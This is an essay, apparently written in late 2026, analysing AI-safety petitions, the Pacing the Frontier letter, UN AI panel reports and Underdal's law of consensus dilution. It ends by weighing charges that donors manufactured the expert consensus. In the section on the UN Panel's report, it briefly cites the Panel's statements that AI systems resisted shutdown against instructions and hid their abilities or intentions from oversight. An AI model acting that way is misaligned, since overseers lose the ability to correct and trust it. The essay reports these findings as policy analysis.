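Tegmark is right that people can make a demand before defining its terms, and Ball is right that the comparison with child labour fails on enforcement. A country that bans child labour protects its own children whatever its neighbours do, and inspectors can see children working. A ban on superintelligence might protect nobody if one developer ignored it, and inspectors would have to judge what a computer program will be able to do.

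Ball's best point is his objection to "until proven safe", though that paraphrase is stricter than the statement, which asks for broad scientific consensus rather than proof. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and would accept a very low risk. He also expects that a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years. But scientists would presumably need to experiment on increasingly capable systems to reach a consensus, and the statement doesn't name anyone to decide which of those experiments already count as building a superintelligence.

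Ball's remark about a flat "never" somewhat weakens his opening argument. A permanent ban would need at least as much enforcement as a conditional one, so if he could have let a call for a permanent ban pass in silence, the lack of an enforcement mechanism can't have been his whole objection. (Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have spoken up anyway.) Alexander's defence therefore survives as a defence of a first step, but the signatories or their allies still have to write a plan.

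### Ten worried officials

Alexander and Mowshowitz both rely on the idea of common knowledge, and a small example shows how a list of names could matter. Ten officials in one ministry each privately worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each will say so in a meeting only if at least four of the others will too, because colleagues can dismiss a lone alarmist more easily than a group of five.

Suppose ten officials are worried, but each guesses that only two of the other nine share the worry. Two is below the threshold of four, so all ten keep quiet. Each then takes the others' silence as evidence that the guess was about right or too high, and the ministry looks unworried.

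Next, a pollster tells each of them in confidence that all ten are worried. This may not help. One official, Ana, now knows this, but she doesn't know that the others know it too. If she thinks they still believe they are nearly alone, she will expect them to stay silent and stay silent too. The others reason the same way.

A public petition can get officials who privately agree about AI to say so, because signing is itself a way of speaking out. Suppose a ministry has ten such officials, each willing to speak only if at least four others do. If five sign, each has the four companions they need, and the other five see enough speakers to join them. The whole ministry then speaks out, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. If only three sign, the other seven stay silent and the three signatories probably regret signing. Organisers can reduce that risk by collecting names privately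 and publishing them only when they have enough.

Real petitions mostly carry the names of scientists, executives and celebrities, who don't count towards Ana's four colleagues. Those names might still make her less afraid to speak. A commenter who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote on Mowshowitz's post about the 2026 letter that credible public signals "give them cover" to take a wider range of actions.

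The political cover a petition gives officials can have very uneven effects. Suppose a ministry has ten officials, and a letter from Nobel laureates makes one willing to speak out alone, a second willing to follow one colleague, a third willing to follow two and a fourth willing to follow three, while the other six still need four. The first speaks, the next three join one after another, and then the other six join. But if the second official is on leave, only the first speaks. The same letter could therefore have a large effect in one ministry and little in another, which is part of why the effects of petitions are so hard to measure.

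In some ministries, a list would not help. The officials may already know what their colleagues think, or they may keep quiet because the minister told them to. All ten may also speak up and still answer to a superior who disagrees. Michael Kratsios knew who was worried when he turned down Amodei and Altman's request for international safeguards at the Security Council. If the minister does listen, the ten will need something to propose, so they will still face Ball's question, though with more people available to answer it.

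### Persuading people who aren't worried

The example assumed that the officials were already worried. If they aren't, a petition has to persuade them, and there is little evidence on whether a list of names can. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the related effect of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

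About 180 people attended the event, and the researchers could match before-and-after answers for 89 of them. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one, from the 40–60% range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change. Newcomers' estimates changed most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

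The respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the study. They also answered under the survey's stated assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the numbers. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted.

Even taken at face value, the study shows only that an hour of argument in a lecture hall changed people's estimates, not that a one-sentence petition would do the same or that policy would change. It also suggests that signing may ask little of the signer. Before Soares had spoken, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction risk. In a July 2023 poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed with it. Even with majority support for the sentence, Congress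 could still have had no bill to vote on.

### After the pause letter

No AI lab carried out the six-month pause that the 2023 letter demanded, and no government imposed one. The letter was more specific than the later statements, giving a length of time and a rough threshold, but the signatories didn't say how to tell whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the early calls for a moratorium weren't linked to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which labs could use to decide when to stop. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A pause on that basis would at least have given lab managers a trigger to write into their procedures.

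The pause letter may also have helped make AI a higher priority for the British government, but the order of events can't show whether it did. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* noted that the government published its AI white paper on the same day as the article. Ministers promised a "pro-innovation" approach and said they would avoid "heavy-handed legislation". The letter was only a few days old, so they can't have written this in reply to it, and it is a fair record of what they intended beforehand. By November, Britain was hosting an AI Safety Summit. Something had raised the subject's priority, and possible causes include the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement, private lobbying and the experience of using GPT-4.

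### The Red Lines deadline

As of 5 December 2026, 26 days before the campaign's deadline, no international agreement that enforces AI red lines is in operation.

The UN Secretary-General's recent requests show how far off a policy mechanism is. On 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). If they keep to his schedule, they will finish about eleven months after the Red Lines campaign's deadline. The summit's closing declaration included a request for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. The next day, Guterres again urged governments to start negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails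 for AI*, 2026). Limits on such weapons are among the campaign's examples of red lines, and states haven't started those talks either.

There is also no sign of the organisers' more modest target, a resolution or ministerial statement to start negotiations. The closest step came in September, when more than 20 national leaders called for binding safety measures, but their call fell short of opening negotiations.

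Outside the UN, the nearest thing to a red line is an understanding between the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The understanding falls well short of what the petition's signatories wanted, because it covers only two countries and there is no published way to check compliance.

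The 2026 understanding looks more like an extension of earlier diplomacy than a response to the Red Lines campaign. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists human control of nuclear launch decisions as a principle that the United States and China had already agreed on. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the superintelligence statement, said that Xi had personally asked to add that agreement to his last meeting with President Biden, which took place before the campaign began.

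The lack of a mechanism doesn't fully explain why the campaign has failed so far. Its organisers had a road map with a named forum and a date, and others have since drafted much more. For example, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported the view of a project called AI100 that rules against AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. If that is right, a better-drafted petition would also have been refused.

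### Pacing the Frontier

The most interesting test of what a petition can achieve is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The letter warned that AI systems might soon do much of AI research themselves and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. It asked the US government to back an "international effort" to build the technical tools and institutions for controlling the pace of this automated development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

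The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them (nearly a quarter) anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one early count, which used headcounts from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

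The letter offers some evidence for the common-knowledge defence. Mowshowitz took it as a sign that support was stronger than he and others had thought. Kokotajlo revised his forecasts the same day and became more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Both follow the labs closely, and neither had known how many employees would say this in public. But the employees' shared position is fairly narrow. The Decoder observed that the signatories don't agree with each other, and people who want brakes available can hold very different views on when to use them.

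Several events that might look like results of the letter came before it. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI also paused some of its training, but Sam Altman attributed that to the Hugging Face break-in (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The employees wrote that they were building on monitoring work "already underway", and Mowshowitz read that phrase as a pitch to the White House.

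The letter's clearest consequence was a set of proposals for domestic regulation, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published on 5 August in *How to pace the US frontier*. They said they had spent most of a week working them out after the letter. As Alexander had said was possible, a plan followed the declaration of a value, although outside researchers wrote the plan and called it tentative. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) applied the letter's phrase to the coming talks between the two governments.

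State politicians used similar language. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to coordinate on pacing, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They described alarming behaviour by AI models as a "warning shot", so the incidents may have influenced them more than the employees did. They also addressed companies, whereas the employees had asked the federal government for help.

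Federal policy didn't move in the direction the employees wanted. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Congress remained divided and inactive (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The closest match to an "international effort" is the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in late September. Concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), and the letter may have added to that concern. But their governments had discussed AI in May, before the letter existed. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported talk of a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, which could be useful but wouldn't control the pace of development.

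No known government or company decision can be traced to the letter after four months, though that is a short time in which to judge a request to build new institutions. The request also still lacked detail about policy mechanisms. Tim Fist, one of the policy analysts who responded, pointed out that the letter neither specifies interventions nor provides lawmakers with conclusive evidence of the risk. He suggested starting with transparency, government expertise and better enforcement of chip export controls.

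The employees have a form of leverage that Nobel laureates lack, because they can refuse to work, but they didn't use it or threaten to. They had little quarrel with their employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post contrasted this with the letter of November 2023 in which OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him. In that case, nearly the whole company threatened to leave, the demand was simple, and the people who received it could grant it within days.

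A threat in 2026 would have to work differently, because each lab says it can't safely slow down alone. Researchers at all the leading American labs would need to refuse the same kind of work at the same time, and Chinese labs could still continue. The researchers may also have limited time. Mowshowitz expects AI lab employees to lose their leverage, and by June Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

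## Does the search for agreement dilute warnings of catastrophe?

The narrow request in *Pacing the Frontier* let people who disagreed about a slowdown sign the same letter. Anyone who needs many signatures has to make compromises like this. Critics of the UN route think it gives up far too much to get agreement. They say that by the time 40 experts or 193 governments can accept a text about AI, the danger of a catastrophe has become one worry among dozens.

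Dilution here means that people sign a text weaker than many of them would have written alone. A weak text isn't enough to prove dilution, because the signatories may not be very worried.

### How agreement weakens a text

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described how the need for agreement weakens what governments adopt in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious program" applies when every significant party has to agree and the parties judge a proposal only on its merits. Governments will then adopt only what the least enthusiastic of them accepts. A government that is content with no agreement has no reason to give way, so governments that want more must choose between a weak text and none.

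Relaxing either condition changes the result. If the keen governments can go ahead without the reluctant one, its objections matter only as much as its participation does. If they can offer it something unrelated, such as market access in exchange for a smaller fishing quota, it may accept a rule it dislikes.

Scientists who write a joint assessment can weaken it even if no government interferes. In *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science*, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the UN's climate panel on these grounds. The panel's report that year projected a sea-level rise of roughly 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because existing models couldn't represent it well. The panel disclosed the omission, but a hurried planner could easily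 have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted assessments to set out extreme possibilities and disagreements alongside the consensus.

Suppose five scientists think a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another five think the chance is 20%. All ten could sign a consensus statement saying that scientists don't yet understand the risk well. Their average estimate is 10.5%, which would alarm most ministers, but a minister who read the statement would learn neither the average nor how far the scientists disagreed.

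Authors can also dilute a warning by adding other topics to the report. If each of ten authors has a favourite subject, the easiest way to reach agreement is to include all ten. The most worried scientist may get the full warning into the report, but readers may still overlook it among the other nine topics.

### Five states and one rulebook

Underdal's law matters more in some situations than in others. Suppose five states are negotiating rules for AI developers, with strictness measured on a scale from 0 to 10. State A will accept rules up to 1, B up to 3, C up to 6, D up to 8 and E up to 9. A and B together hold 90% of the world's AI computing power.

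If all five must agree, the rule has a strictness of 1. C, D and E could form a club and adopt a rule with a strictness of 6, but it would cover only 10% of the computing power.

| Arrangement | Strictness | Computing power covered | Average strictness worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| C, D and E only | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| All five at 1, with C, D and E at 6 | 1 or 6 | 100% | 1.5 |

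The last column multiplies strictness by coverage. The strict states do best by signing the weak universal text and then going further among themselves, but even that achieves little. A majority vote wouldn't help much either, because C, D and E could outvote the others and adopt a text of 6, but A would still accept nothing above 1.

If C is the reluctant one instead, it accepts rules only up to 1. A and B, which still hold 90% of the computing power between them, each accept rules up to 6, while D and E still accept rules up to 8 and 9.

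| Arrangement | Strictness | Computing power covered | Average strictness worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| A and B only | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

The universal text is as weak as before, but insisting on it now means giving up the far better agreement that A and B could have reached without C. Dilution therefore matters most when the states that control the technology want stricter rules than the rest. If those states are the reluctant ones, requiring consensus makes little difference, because they would ignore a stricter text anyway.

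The average is a crude measure, because the missing 10% would matter much more if a single unregulated laboratory could cause a catastrophe, and because developers might move to C to escape the rule. These risks would give A and B good reason to bring C in later, but no reason to wait for it.

On most questions about frontier AI in late 2026, the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power, appear to want weaker measures than some other states do. Both stayed out of September's call for binding safety measures. On a few narrow matters, such as notifying each other of incidents, the two may want more than some other states do, and they have opened their own channel for those matters.

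But the example is about rules, and a warning can have an effect without anyone complying with it. A senator or a voter can act on a frightening report from Geneva even if the White House rejects it. So diluting a warning can do harm even in cases where diluting a rule would not.

### What the Panel wrote

The July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a fair test, since 40 people from very different fields had to agree on it. The report arranges the evidence under eight findings and then again under seven domains. Its 39 pages of text, from the executive summary to the next steps, are divided roughly as follows.

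| Subject | Findings and domains devoted to it | Approximate space |
|---|---|---|
| Development, access to AI and national capacity | 4 of 15 | 6 pages |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 of 15 | 6 pages |
| Culture, personal wellbeing and child safety | 1 of 15 | 2½ pages |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | None | 2 pages |
| Loss of control over AI | None | 1 page |
| Biological and chemical misuse | None | A few sentences |

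Loss of control gets about as much space in total as a single case study on open-source AI. The Panel twice lists it last among four "prominent" risks, after bias, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The body of the report uses "catastrophic" twice and never uses "extinction".

The Panel's wording is much stronger than the page count suggests. In the executive summary, it writes, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", and adds that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also says the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In its finding on AI agents, the Panel says the danger of losing control grows significantly as systems gain autonomy, and that present oversight can't cope with models that hide their abilities or intentions.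 It ends that finding by asking for liability and oversight rules so that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm", which is close to the limit for a body that may not prescribe policy.

The Panel is more guarded about biological weapons. It says studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, but it lists the extent of the risk among the questions it can't yet answer confidently.

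Oppenheimer's complaint best fits the report's treatment of likelihood. For economic growth, the Panel reports forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, including a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also gives the median from a large survey of economists and other forecasters. For loss of control, it gives neither a range of estimates nor a description of how far experts disagree. Its mandate would have allowed either, since the Panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus.

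Part of this has a more innocent explanation. The Panel summarises published research, and researchers can measure what has already happened. They can report that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, but no one has data on how often a superhuman system escapes human control. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. A report based on published research will tend to give more space to present benefits and harms, even if nobody involved wants to play down a future catastrophe.

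Co-chair Yoshua Bengio was blunter at the launch than the report was. He said science could not guarantee that "AI will not cause catastrophic harm", whether on its own or through malicious users, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). The report's closest statement is that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Bengio's claim is much stronger, because an agent can violate an instruction without causing a catastrophe, for example by deleting the wrong file. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, also went further than the report and spoke of risks "to our species".

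This is some of the best evidence of dilution in the UN record, because it compares what two authors signed with what they said themselves on the same day. However, they are only two of 40 authors, and the others may have thought the report alarming enough. The difference also mattered less to the public than one might expect. A Reuters story by Le Poidevin opened by attributing to the whole Panel the warning that there are no guarantees against catastrophic harm. Newspaper readers therefore saw Bengio's version presented as the Panel's, while diplomats who opened the report read the milder one. The central warning on the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities.

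### Scientists without a government veto

Defenders of the AI Panel point out that governments cannot soften its findings, whereas they can soften the climate panel's. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that critics have said the climate panel's line-by-line approval process produces overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The AI Panel had full discretion over what went into its report. Its members affirm broad agreement without having to endorse every point.

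This freedom seems to have mattered in September. In its July report, the Panel had suggested future briefs on the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI in space, courts and financial markets. Its first brief was instead about the Hugging Face break-in. A panel that needed 193 governments to approve its subject would hardly have published such a brief within weeks.

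However, the pressures that Oppenheimer described arise among scientists, so independence from governments doesn't remove them. In August 2024, before member states had settled the Panel's design, Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN could dilute its content on AI risks and also lack the political legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. They recommended two reports: a broad one that scientists and governments would write together at the UN, and a fast, narrow one on advanced AI that independent scientists would write elsewhere.

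Member states chose a broad report by independent scientists, the combination that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. But a narrow report also exists, the International AI Safety Report, and the Panel cites it repeatedly. Policymakers who want a whole report about dangerous AI can read that one, so the Panel's breadth is less of a drawback as long as governments keep funding both.

### What governments converged on

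Governments could directly shape the outcome of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the months beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments therefore wanted something different from the companies, academics and campaigners around them, and their priorities didn't simply reflect a general lack of interest in safety.

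The national statements varied a good deal. International lawyers who compared them in EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all asked for AI grounded in human rights law. The lawyers thought basic principles of governance wouldn't supply common ground either. Many delegations called for coordination but said little about where states could work to stop AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security. Access to AI was the only recurring theme that looked likely to produce commitments.

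The Dialogue's two co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists (ODET is the UN's office for digital technologies):

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so countries need investment and shared technology.
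- Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout AI's life cycle and, in particular, protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

None of these areas mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Few governments would object to any of them, as Underdal's law predicts. But we can't tell from the list whether the reluctant governments blocked something stronger or few governments asked for it.

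The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcribes the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, where severe risks were supposed to come up. The session also covered the compatibility of national rules, and its opening speakers talked mostly about that. A facilitator compared AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with an adapter. Costa Rica proposed what it called minimal viable interoperability, in which governments would work out shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages before the next Dialogue. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, was one of the few to raise the most severe risks, and she wanted precautionary action on them. She also recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked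 the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Neither request made it into the four areas of convergence.

Even agreeing on terms would be harder than it sounds. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the session that his company had tried to map different sets of AI rules onto each other. Under an international standard, he said, "transparency" meant that a developer could explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. Governments could all sign a text that calls for transparency and understand it to impose different duties. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, published before the first session, warned against this kind of "de minimis consensus language", which each country would interpret for itself.

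Child protection stood out among the co-chairs' themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), and it comes with fairly precise demands. The United Nations reported that Guterres has called for a pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach for child-specific dangers, with independent oversight. Companies would also have to stop their AI from generating sexual images of children and ensure that their systems connect a child in distress with a human being. These demands are far more specific than anything the co-chairs recorded about frontier AI. A universal forum can therefore be precise about a harm that nearly every government already wants to stop. A government that gets used to asking for independent tests before release might later ask for them on behalf of adults, though nobody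 has shown that this happens.

### Critics who want a different warning

Many critics of the UN texts would not share the concern that warnings of catastrophe have been diluted. Before Geneva, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety", which it thought had dominated earlier summits. It wanted governments to deal with harms that people already suffer, especially in poorer countries, including the exploitation of workers who label data, unequal access to education and gender-based violence. These groups see the broader agenda that worries safety advocates as a correction to an earlier imbalance.

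Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the Panel played down the role of companies. He traces the definition of an AI system through several official texts. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined it as a system that pursues "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The Panel then left out objectives and wrote of machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio also objects, for example, to the Panel's remark that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". In his account, training on human feedback strengthened the tendency, and executives released the product anyway. He blames the search for a neutral consensus, which he says kept the Panel from naming conflicts between the AI industry and the people it harms. He also blames Bengio's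 focus on existential risk, which he considers free advertising for companies that like to sound powerful.

Salvaggio somewhat overstates his case, since the Panel does write that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and deployment, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". But he has a point about the definition, and it should also interest people who worry about loss of control. If deception in AI models comes from developers' training choices, a regulator knows whom to regulate. Naming the developers would make both warnings more specific.

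The clearest case of governments dropping an expert warning also concerns corporate power. According to McNeil, the UN's earlier advisory body warned in 2023 that a few private companies were accumulating AI capabilities, but the Global Digital Compact adopted the next year, which all member states had to accept, largely left this concern out. McNeil credits the new Panel with addressing the subject more directly than its predecessors, but criticizes it for not recommending that control over computing power and data be redistributed. Since the Panel may not prescribe policy, that criticism should be directed at the governments that wrote its mandate.

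### Breadth now, depth later

Most governments may listen only if the agenda is broad. Pouget and colleagues argued that a narrow focus on advanced AI would frustrate countries that fear missing out on the technology, including China, France and many poorer states, and that findings these countries ignore may not lead to much action. Narrow efforts have attracted a smaller group. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Even in this group, the Irish representative on the report's expert panel objected in 2024 that the interim version was "excessively negative" in tone. Nearly 170 states came to Geneva, but attending a meeting about access to AI does not show that they are worried about losing control of it.

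Pouget and colleagues also saw that a wider scope would give participants more to disagree about. They imagined that Britain and the United States might complain that others were watering down the discussion of risk. In 2026, however, the American government complained that there was too much talk of risk.

Breadth could also help through the exception in Underdal's law, since it gives governments something to trade. In the second version of the five-state example, A and B could offer C access to computing power in exchange for accepting a rule of 6, which might turn a deal between two states into a universal one. This wouldn't work in the first version, where the reluctant states already own nearly all the computing power and the others have little to offer. So trading access for safety looks most promising once the big powers want strict rules, which they don't at present. The Panel suggests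 that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, could help countries pool money and computing power, but its report doesn't tie that help to safety commitments.

Defenders' most hopeful argument is that shallow agreements sometimes deepen. The treaties on the ozone layer are the usual example. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. The early meetings helped by giving negotiators a place to bring new evidence. But the United States, a leading producer of these chemicals, also pushed for stronger action than many other countries wanted, substitutes were on the way, and the Montreal agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

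The UN talks on autonomous weapons show what can happen without those advantages. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without saying whether it would be binding. Frustrated governments also took the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024, 166 states voted for further consultations in New York and only three, including Russia, voted against. By late November 2026, negotiations on a binding treaty still hadn't begun.

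Leaving the consensus forum produced a bigger majority but no treaty, because the states with the most advanced weapons programmes could still refuse to join one. The consensus rule therefore can't be the only cause of the delay. But it gave reluctant governments 12 years in which they could take part in talks and say diplomacy was under way.

The AI Dialogue is much younger, and it would be unfair to expect a treaty from two days of meetings. Costa Rica's proposal offers an earlier and easier test. By May 2027 it should be clear whether governments have agreed on shared terms and on a common form for reporting incidents. These steps would require little of the United States and China and could later support stricter rules.

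## Is the expert consensus on AI risk real or manufactured?

People who complain of dilution think experts are more worried than their joint texts suggest. Other critics think experts are much less worried, and that a few organisers have made a minority view look like the opinion of a whole field. This is the charge of manufactured consensus, and the people who make it may mean any of four things:

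- A few rich donors pay for the organisations that collect the signatures.
- Many signatories don't believe what the public takes them to have said.
- Organisers leave out the experts who disagree.
- The members of official panels aren't independent of companies or governments.

Whether the expert consensus on AI risk is real or manufactured involves several questions, each needing its own evidence. Grant records can show who funded an organisation, but finding out what signatories believe requires asking them, and finding out how many experts disagree requires surveying experts who never signed. A panel's independence depends on its members' jobs and interests and on the rules they work under.

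### The donors

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that the American public's distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by what he called propaganda money (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed crypto exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt puts their combined spending above $1 billion and names Moskovitz's organisation, Open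 Philanthropy, as by far the largest donor. She considers the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

The funding links are real. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, had already reported that Open Philanthropy had funded both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which between them organised three of the four statements. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, answered that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million. The same donors also have ties to the companies, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Open Philanthropy renamed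 itself Coefficient Giving the same month that Sacks made his charge. The Next Web reported that its chief executive has since said the name "effective altruism" has "a lot of baggage at this point".

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks and that it supports nonpartisan work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, said the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented and "less sinister" than she and Sacks suggest. He added that rich people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is short of money, comparing it with efforts to limit climate change, which received roughly $9 billion to $15 billion from donors in 2023. It also names other funds that advise donors independently. The climate comparison doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's objection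 that there are so few donors, and one donor can dominate a small field more easily than a large one.

Adelstein is right that a donor's wealth or motives can't make a claim false, but a donor can make endorsements less informative. Suppose an official thinks AI is as likely to be a serious danger as not, and then hears five scientists warn that it is. Each scientist is twice as likely to warn if the danger is serious as if it isn't. If the five reached their views independently, the official should double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If all five adopted the view of the same donor, whose judgement is as good as one scientist's, their warnings count as one, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

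The donor might instead have searched among thousands of scientists for five who already believed in the danger. Nobody would have lied or changed their mind for money, but the official would still learn almost nothing about the danger, because the donor could have found five believers whether or not it was serious.

It is hard to say how much of this has happened. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that abundant funding had probably influenced some junior academics who moved into the field. This is believable, though it is only one person's impression. Funding is a less convincing explanation for the most prominent signatories. Yoshua Bengio told Brownell that he had no affiliation with either organisation and didn't consider himself an effective altruist. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction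 risk, had little need for a philanthropist's approval.

The executives did have commercial interests, and some critics use these to support a theory opposite to Sacks's. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that the heads of the big AI companies saw how powerful the extinction story was and pushed it, to the detriment of regulation. Sacks thinks the same story is an attack on the industry. Both theories treat who gains from a warning as a reason to distrust it. By that standard, readers would also have to distrust Sacks, a venture capitalist who has since launched his own political fund for AI.

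### What the public fears

Sacks was mainly talking about public opinion. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that this comparison can't isolate the effect of donations.
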